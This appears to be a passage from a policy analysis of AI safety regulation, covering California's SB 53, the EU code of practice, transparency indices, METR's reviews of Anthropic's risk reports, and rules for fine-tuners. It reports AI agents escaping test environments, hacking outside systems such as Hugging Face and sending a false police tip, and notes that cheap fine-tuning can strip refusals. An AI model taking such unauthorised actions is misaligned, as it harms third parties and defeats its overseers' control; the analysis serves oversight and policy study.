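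Other frontier labs also had frameworks before the law required them. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, Google in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. xAI released a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and published it in August. The law therefore changed the consequences of ignoring a framework more than it changed which companies had one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

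California does not require smaller model makers to publish safety frameworks, but some have promised to do so voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish frameworks, and a few more joined later. By the end of 2025, the research group METR had found published frameworks from 12 companies. These included Cohere and Magic, both much smaller than a frontier lab, but not Mistral or Zhipu, which had also made the pledge.

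### The developers nobody can count

Developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but earn less than $500 million a year fall between the two groups. They must submit transparency and incident reports to the state, but the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes civil penalties only for large frontier developers.

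This middle group has no compliance record and may have no members. Published estimates of SB 53's reach name only big companies, and they disagree. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, but also claims that no existing model meets the computation threshold. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three models that meet it, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI.

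Analysts disagree partly because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. Of 13 companies examined in 2025, only IBM and Writer did, and the models thought to have used the most computation came from some of the most secretive developers. A well-funded laboratory could cross the computation threshold that triggers duties without outsiders knowing.

### Who signed the EU code?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives model makers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every maker of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for makers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

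Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has since shrunk to 21. At least one small firm, Accexible, was on an earlier Commission list but is missing from this one. It may have withdrawn or stopped making models that the AI Act covers.

Three frontier labs (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) have signed the whole EU code of practice, though Google warned about the AI Act's side effects. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that don't sign lose the legal certainty the code offers. Meta declined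 anyway, saying the code went beyond the Act.

Smaller model makers, such as Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Pleias, make up more than half of the full signatories, but they may still sign at a lower rate than frontier labs. Three of the roughly five frontier labs signed in full. About 13 smaller companies did, possibly out of hundreds whose models fall under the Act, though no one has published a count. Signing also commits a small company to less, because the safety chapter has little effect on a developer without a systemic-risk model.

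No Chinese developer is on the list, but some may have fewer duties than their reputation suggests. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Since DeepSeek released R1's weights under an open licence, it probably has to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It has until August 2027 to provide both because R1 was already on the market when the rules took effect. DeepSeek may have more duties for its later models.

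### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of model makers. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data or which outside parties tested its model for risks. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 89% of the scores. They settled the rest by discussion, then sent each company its results and let it respond.

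The table shows 13 companies in three groups. The grouping is debatable, since Meta and xAI don't always have a model near the top and DeepSeek sometimes comes close. The risk column combines ten of the 100 indicators, five on how the company assesses risks and five on how it reduces them.

| Company | Transparency score (out of 100) | Risk disclosures (out of 10) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier labs** | | | |
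| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | Signed |
| Google | 41 | 3 | Signed |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | Signed |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | Not signed |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | Safety chapter only |
| **Smaller model makers** | | | |
| Writer | 72 | 4 | Signed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 | Not signed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | Not signed |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | Signed |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Not signed |
| **Other large companies** | | | |
| IBM | 95 | 9 | Signed |
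| Amazon | 39 | 5 | Signed |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | Not signed |

(The paper gives lower totals for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, but its averages match the figures here.)

The smaller model makers average 40 and the frontier labs 33. On risk disclosures, the frontier labs score higher, averaging 3.6 out of ten against 2.6 for the smaller model makers. With five companies in each group, neither gap means much. Scores vary far more within each group, from 14 to 46 among frontier labs and from 14 to 72 among smaller model makers.

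Wan and colleagues report averages of 46.4 for established technology firms and 35.6 for start-ups. Their start-ups include OpenAI and Anthropic, so the comparison is about a company's age and other businesses more than its resources. They list xAI as an established firm in their text, but the 46.4 is correct only if xAI is left out. With xAI counted as established, the averages are 41 for established firms and 40 for start-ups.

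Wan and colleagues observed that smaller companies tend to reveal more about how they build models, while the big labs use their greater resources to write policies on acceptable use, model behaviour and privacy. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computation and labour behind a model. Companies have reason to keep quiet about their data because of copyright lawsuits, and to hide a lead in computing power from rivals.

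Who a company sells to also seems to affect how much it discloses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. These customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, so they ask more detailed questions about its training data than the public does. Amazon is an exception, scoring only 39 although it also sells its models mainly to businesses.

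Whether a company releases its model weights is also a poor predictor of its score. The five companies that released the weights of their main model averaged 50, compared with 35 for the other eight, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, averaged about 30.

A score also reflects how much work a company put into the exercise. The seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54. The other six, including Anthropic, averaged 25, based on public information the researchers had to search for. AI21 Labs gained 19 points just by answering the researchers' first assessment. A company with few staff to spare could therefore score badly without being secretive, although AI21 Labs and Writer are small and both prepared their own reports.

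The index also leaves out companies that might have lowered either group's average. The researchers contacted 23 developers, but Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, as did smaller firms such as Cohere. Stability AI and Zhipu did not reply. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

These scores don't measure legal compliance. Most indicators don't correspond to any legal duty, and a company can obey the AI Act by sending documents to a regulator without publishing them. Mistral signed the whole EU code and scored 18, while AI21 Labs refused to sign and scored 66.

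### Grades and voluntary promises

The AI Safety Index is meant to measure safety itself as well as disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling very capable systems. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−.

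The three leading labs did better than the rest, but money alone doesn't explain the grades. Meta and xAI received the same grade as Zhipu and DeepSeek, though they can spend many times more. The index covered no small Western model makers. Its experts rely heavily on published documents and company questionnaires, so a small developer that tests its models carefully but writes little about it would probably receive a poor grade.

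Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the evidence they had made public of keeping promises to the Biden White House from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies that signed first, mostly leading model developers, generally scored higher than those that signed later. But the later group included Nvidia and IBM, which are both very large, so the difference probably has more to do with how central frontier models are to a company's business than with its size.

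The weakest results concerned security. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their model weights from theft, according to Wan and colleagues. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index had disclosed something, partly because the researchers had asked. Some of the companies that disclosed nothing may still have had good security, since counting disclosures doesn't measure what companies do in private.

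### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined whether labs' safety arguments hold up, rather than just counting their documents. It has done so most publicly with Anthropic, whose 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. The report covers models that might pursue their own goals, models that speed up AI research, and models that help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

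In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed for METR the company's assessment of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

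In the terms used for hazard plans and privacy policies, Anthropic had complied formally and exceeded the law's requirements, but METR doubted that the document could serve its main purpose. The conclusion might be true but poorly supported. If METR is right that the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the assurance weakens with each more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

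In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, after receiving much more internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

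Giving outside assessors more access did not always make more information public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for a safety-minded company, but the redactions leave outsiders to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see.

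Anthropic also disclosed its own failures. Its August report raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and revealed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous requests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other failures, including a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a company that cared solely about its reputation could have published far less.

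### Incidents that Anthropic found late

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems three times during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the test environment had connected them to the real internet.

Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search mistakenly left out a set of records. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, and the missing records contained a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

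The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months at a company with more safety staff than most model makers have employees. It was discovered partly because an outside group was about to examine the records. A small developer might not have an outside reviewer or the money for such a large search, and it might not have kept the records.

In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute, not Anthropic, first reported the incident.

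In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its models, some of them on American government websites. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia. Fortune reported in October that the police marked the tip as spam but called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

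Anthropic's explanation has changed. A letter to Congress, which the company later walked back, blamed the first incidents on the faulty set-up rather than on the models' goals. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them both to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second account is more candid and fits the evidence better, since a misconfigured network explains how a model reached the internet but not what it did there.

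Whether any of this broke a safety law is less clear. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. If it doesn't, the event must meet another criterion, such as the model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A lab therefore might not have to report a loss of control to the state, even if the model disrupted a stranger's computers.

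### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which agents running on its experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later.

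The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested such models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

If the state proves these claims, they would show a wide gap between compliance on paper and compliance in practice. But the complaint gives only the state's account, and no court has ruled on it. "Lost control" may also cover anything from an agent that opened a forbidden web page to one that attacked another company. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", conceding that it was serious but not that it was unlawful.

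The first page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to businesses of any size, so a five-person model maker that made false safety claims could face the same kind of suit. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) and ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) both report the allegation that OpenAI endangered the public. California legislators had described SB 53 as "very light-touch" in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), so it's not surprising that the state turned to broader laws after a serious incident.

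Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. A large company can afford to contest each demand for documents for months, an advantage that compliance figures don't capture. A small company may hand over everything because it can't pay the lawyers. The large company then has fewer proven violations, at least for a while.

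### Does the AI Act cover research tests?

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

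The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that a lab therefore has no duty under the Act to prevent or report losing control of an unreleased model during a test, however much damage the model does.

There are good arguments on the other side. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a working company is acting in the real world, though the Act's drafters probably had planned trials in mind. The exemption also does not clearly cover models already on sale, such as the Claude model behind the false police tip. Both companies have also signed the EU code, whose safety chapter calls for risk management throughout a model's development.

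The companies could also contest fines for most of the known incidents, because these took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

The research exemption applies to developers of any size, but it matters most to frontier labs because they have the most capable unreleased models and run the most tests on them. If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest on this testing, which may be where the largest developers are most dangerous.

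### Why recorded violations mislead

The public record contains serious failures at Anthropic and OpenAI and almost none at smaller model makers. But the number of recorded violations depends on how many duties a company has, how often it breaks them, and how often someone notices.

Suppose a frontier lab has 40 duties and breaks 5% of them, while a smaller developer has eight and breaks 25%. Each breaks two duties. If outsiders detect 80% of the lab's violations but only 10% of the smaller developer's, the lab will have an average of 1.6 violations on record and the smaller developer 0.2. The lab will look eight times as bad, even though its violation rate is one-fifth of the smaller developer's.

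These numbers are invented, but detection does seem to differ widely. A victim told OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, a government institute reported the British incident, and Anthropic found the January case while preparing for an outside review. Smaller developers rarely get such attention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The gap may widen, since the six large companies in the White House Accord have promised outside audits and no small model maker has.

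Large paper mills also drew more enforcement and presented the same difficulty, but Gray and Shadbegian had government records on every mill in their sample. Nobody has comparable records for model makers, and the smaller ones have produced hardly any.

Small model makers could also be safer because their models are less capable, even if they are no more careful. A model that can't carry out a complex cyberattack is unlikely to escape its developer's control and launch one, however careless the testing. METR gave much the same reason for judging the risk from Anthropic's models to be low. As cheaper models improve, this protection will weaken for small developers too, and few of them have outsiders checking whether it still holds.

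## What happens to the rules when a developer fine-tunes someone else's model?

A small developer that trains its own model usually ends up with a weaker one than a frontier lab's. But a fine-tuner starts with a model that someone else has already paid to train, so one person with a few rented chips can release a model about as capable as the original, with different safeguards.

Researchers differ in how broadly they define modifying someone else's model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the hosting site Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and trained them further, compressed them or merged them with others. Copying a model's design or code doesn't count. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung's *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) also includes changes outside the weights, such as adding software that lets a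 model act as an agent.

### How a small change can weaken a safeguard

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, using much less data than they used to build its abilities. Further training can undo the refusals while leaving the abilities largely intact. Williams and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers did this at low cost. In one, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, and the company's checks didn't stop them.

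Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Another of these studies found that training on common, harmless data made models less safe, whether or not the original developer had released the weights. A company that trains a model on its customers' emails might get better answers about refunds but also a model more willing to help with a crime, and it would have to test for that to find out.

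Fine-tuning can add abilities too. Davidson and colleagues, whose work Williams and colleagues draw on, compared various improvements made after a model's initial training with the extra training computation needed to raise its test scores by the same amount. Most of the improvements were equivalent to increasing computation more than fivefold, and many to increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Those results date from 2023, and developers now build many of these techniques into their own models, so a fine-tuner today may have less to gain. Still, a law based on how much computation a fine-tuner used can miss a change that takes little computation but has a large effect.

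Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused harm. One reason may be that investigators seldom ask whether someone altered the model. For example, people have used image models to make fake sexual pictures of real people, but news reports rarely establish which version was used.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the computation that went into the original model as an indication of such a change.

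Suppose the original training took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the line is 10<sup>24</sup>. The model has 70 billion parameters, and a fine-tuner trains all of them on one billion tokens, roughly the text of several thousand books. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes

6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>9</sup> = 4.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP,

which is 0.04% of the line. The fine-tuner would need about 2.4 trillion tokens to reach it.

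The Commission set the threshold as a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. With a fixed threshold, someone adapting a large model would reach it with less data than someone adapting a small one.

A cutoff set as a fraction of the original model's training compute is only useful if the fine-tuner knows that figure, and developers rarely publish it. If the fine-tuner can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if the original model poses a systemic risk and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP if it doesn't.

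| Computation used for the original model | Line if the fine-tuner knows this figure | Line if it can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, no systemic risk | 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
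| 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, systemic risk | 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

In the second and fourth rows, the threshold is 30 times lower for a fine-tuner that doesn't know the original model's training compute. A small customer could therefore become a regulated provider because a large supplier kept that figure secret. This should be uncommon, since a fine-tuner can often estimate the figure from the model's published size and training data, and the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. The run of one billion tokens would also reach only 1.3% of the lower threshold.

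### What a fine-tuner above the line must do

A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and training data summary have to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The exemption for openly licensed models applies to fine-tuners too, and it also removes the need for a representative.

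The fine-tuner's duties are much heavier if the original model poses a systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, so the fine-tuner takes on all the duties for such models. The Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

A fine-tuner may even turn a model that wasn't classed as a systemic risk into one that is. Under the guidelines, a provider that builds on existing weights must count the computation used to produce them in its total. If a company takes a model trained with 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and adds 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, it has used more than a third of the original computation, and the total of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> is above the threshold for systemic risk.

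The counting rules are more lenient for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers. The developer must count the computation used to generate those answers, unless they are public, but not the computation used to train the larger model. It can therefore benefit from a frontier lab's training without adding that computation to its own total.

The Commission expected few fine-tuners to become providers at first, but Cursor may be one of them. If only a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, as a Cursor vice-president said, Cursor's own training used nine times the amount at which the Commission would expect it to become a provider. Cursor could argue that a model specialised in writing software isn't general-purpose, though that would be easier to argue if the model could do nothing else.

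The European Commission repeated the one-third rule unchanged in an April 2026 list of answers for companies. The Commission may revise the rule as fine-tuners use more computation. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has mostly worked through technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

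### What the rule leaves uncovered

Someone who uses 4.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to strip the safeguards from a powerful model is in an unclear legal position. The change may well alter the model's systemic risk, which is part of the Commission's main test, but the computation is far below a third of what was used to train the original model. The guidelines treat this threshold as only an indication, so the Commission could still argue that the fine-tuner is a provider. The fine-tuner could reply that the Commission's public summary presents the threshold as the specific condition and says that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

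It is also unclear who is responsible for a small modification. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider remains responsible, even though it didn't make the change. Orrick sees an exception if the fine-tuner markets the model under its own name or trademark. But fine-tuners often rename their models, so a broad reading of that exception would make many of them providers. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's "exceptional circumstances".

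Timing is a further problem, according to *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025), by Endal, Vcric and colleagues, who work in compliance. The original provider of an older model has until August 2027 to comply, but a company that substantially modifies the model before then may have duties straight away, and may have to meet them without the original provider's documents.

The Act's rules on finished systems, such as the transparency rule for chatbots and the bans on certain practices, apply no matter how little computation a fine-tuner used. A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or adapting another system to a high-risk use. A fine-tuner that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants will have all the duties of a high-risk provider once those duties take effect.

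These rules have a gap, though, because the Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. A person who posts modified weights online has not necessarily built a system. If the modification is also below the one-third threshold, that person may have no duties under either set of rules. The people who download the weights may never build a product that a regulator sees.

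Companies seem to design their products to avoid crossing these boundaries. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold chatbots based on GPT-4 under a new name, and Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks. Both adapted models by giving them instructions and access to documents, without retraining them, and ruled out high-risk uses. Each concluded that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model. If this was deliberate, it looks like lawful avoidance, but both companies may simply have had no need to retrain anything. Both also kept records or adopted governance policies beyond what they thought the law required. One of the article's contributors works for the firm that advised the IT company, so these companies are probably more careful than most.

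### How California counts later training

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the first stage of training and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for later stages is therefore covered, with a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

The wording is less clear when two companies do the training. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes in the compute total "the original training run" and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 10<sup>23</sup>. The fine-tuner is a frontier developer if it has to count the original run, but its own work uses only a thousandth of the threshold.

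Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the computing total as cumulative but leaves open whether it carries over from one company to another. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the bill passed, argues that people who fine-tune someone else's model have no duties under it. A reader objected that the bill's sentence about the original training run seems to include them. The newsletter has the better argument, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computation that "the person has used", and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a court could read that definition together with the sentence about the original run and decide otherwise.

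Even then, most fine-tuners would have little at stake. A fine-tuner with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, which carry no civil penalty under SB 53. A bank or retailer above that revenue would need a full safety framework for a model it had only adapted. The vetoed SB 1047 was more explicit about fine-tuning. It would have covered models fine-tuned with more than a set amount of computation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

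SB 53 is also unclear about when the original developer must publish a new report. The developer must publish one before it deploys a "substantially modified version" of its model. The law defines deploying as making a model available to others, which the developer doesn't do when a stranger posts an altered copy, though the newsletter's author worried that the rule could cover such versions. It is less clear whether the developer is deploying a modified version when a customer fine-tunes the model on the developer's own servers. The law also doesn't define a substantial modification, and leaves each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides what counts as one.

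### What fine-tuners publish about their models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) provides the broadest evidence on fine-tuners' behaviour. It analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using family trees to link each fine-tuned model to the one it was built from. It then tracked changes from parent to descendant in licences, languages and model cards, the pages on which developers describe a model and its limits.

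Model cards became shorter over successive generations of fine-tuning, and more of them used templates or automatically generated text. If the parent's card is thorough, a short card describing only the fine-tuner's changes may be enough. The EU would require no more than that from a fine-tuner above the one-third threshold. But text from a template is unlikely to mention that a particular round of training weakened a particular safeguard.

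Fine-tuners' documentation shrinks, which may be because most of them have no easily checked list of things to disclose. The GDPR gave firms such a list, and German firms' privacy policies became more complete under it.

Licences tended to change from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones, which allow almost any use, or to copyleft ones, which require later versions to keep the same terms. The researchers found this counter-intuitive, since one would expect a restrictive licence to bind models built from the original. Some fine-tuners may be breaking the original terms, perhaps without having read them. Others may have permission, as Cursor had from Moonshot. In either case, if the first developer's licence banned dangerous uses, that ban may be missing from the licences of models a few generations later.

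The changes the study found in licences and model cards suggest that information and conditions attached to a model get lost as people pass it on. These changes don't amount to breaches of AI law, because few of the fine-tuners are likely to have duties as model providers. The study also doesn't show whether small fine-tuners document less than large ones, because it counts models rather than companies, and a model on Hugging Face may come from a student or a multinational.

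### Three ways to regulate modified models

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three policies. A government could regulate fine-tuners directly, make the original developers limit the risk, or rely on liability and voluntary guidance.

Regulating fine-tuners directly would let an authority act against whoever made a dangerous change. The rules could require fine-tuners to register, update the model's documentation, test the result or report incidents. The main objection is that there are so many fine-tuners. An official who spent an hour on each of those 1.86 million models would need about 1,000 years of full-time work. Williams and colleagues expect that high costs would drive some fine-tuners out of the market, and that others would ignore the rules because they couldn't afford to comply or didn't expect to be caught. Even fine-tuners willing to comply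 may know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their changes.

Original developers are fewer and richer than the companies that fine-tune their models. A government could make them test how their models behave after retraining, leave a margin of safety for likely changes, and use contracts and monitoring to stop dangerous changes. But a developer that has released its weights can't take them back or see what people do with them. Even with a closed model, it can't predict every modification. It might forbid harmless fine-tuning to protect itself, which would hurt the small companies that depend on it. A laboratory barred from training on certain data could also avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.

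Liability and guidance would add no new regulatory duties. Courts could hold a fine-tuner responsible if it carelessly caused harm, including harm that no legislator had foreseen. But a victim would have to prove that the fine-tuner was careless and that the modification caused the harm, with little access to the evidence. By Shavell's analysis, a hobbyist with few assets also has little to lose from a lawsuit over a large accident. Guidance costs less and could help fine-tuners who weaken safeguards by accident, but someone who removes them on purpose will ignore it.

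Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. If that proves insufficient, they would add duties only for fine-tuners of already regulated models who either knowingly make a significant change to a model's safeguards or have other reasons to believe that the risk may have become unacceptable. These fine-tuners would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable or under control.

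This test would cover a deliberate removal of safeguards that used 0.04% of the EU's computation threshold. It works less well when a fine-tuner weakens safeguards by accident, because a company that never tests its model may have no reason to think anything is wrong. A company that tests its model and finds a problem would take on legal duties it might have avoided by not testing. A short compulsory safety test for anyone who fine-tunes a highly capable model would reduce the advantage of not testing, but it would also bring back some of the cost and enforcement problems of regulating fine-tuners directly.

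## Can large suppliers pass duties on to small customers, or police them?

Most product start-ups get their model from a much larger company, on terms the larger company wrote. Those terms can leave the customer with the legal duties and the cost of accidents, and can let the supplier cut off a customer that breaks the law. The contracts are public, so anyone can see what suppliers try to pass on. It is harder to tell whether suppliers can make their customers follow the law, and the best evidence comes from children's apps.

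### What the contracts say

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require each side to obey the laws that apply to it. The customer must judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose, decide whether a person should review them, and warn its own users that the answers may be wrong. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for how it uses the answers.

Both companies offer customers an indemnity, a promise to pay if someone else sues, but only for claims about intellectual property such as copyright. The indemnity doesn't cover a claim that the model discriminated against a job applicant or gave dangerous advice. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) list six exceptions to its indemnity for the model's answers, including one for cases where the customer ignored or switched off a relevant safety feature.

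Customers indemnify suppliers in return. Under OpenAI's agreement, they cover any claim related to the application they built. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenAI edited its customer indemnity in May 2026. Anthropic's clause is narrower and covers claims about forbidden uses or about data the customer put in. It could still apply to a recruitment tool, because the CVs a customer puts in are data.

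Companies that release model weights usually promise customers less and ask less of them. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that offers the model "as is" and disclaims all liability.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek-R1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Claims the customer covers | Its data and forbidden uses | Its application, its content and uses that break the agreement | None |
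| Limit on the supplier's other liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No liability accepted |
| Can the supplier cut the customer off? | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a start-up pays €60,000 a year for a model and loses a €2 million discrimination case because of a fault in the model. Under either company's usual liability limit, the start-up could recover at most €60,000 from the supplier, which is 3% of its loss.

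The limit on liability doesn't apply to indemnities, so the customer could owe the supplier an unlimited amount. The contract can therefore place the cost of an accident on a start-up that can't pay it. A victim who never signed the contract may still be able to sue the supplier, but would have to show that the supplier was legally at fault.

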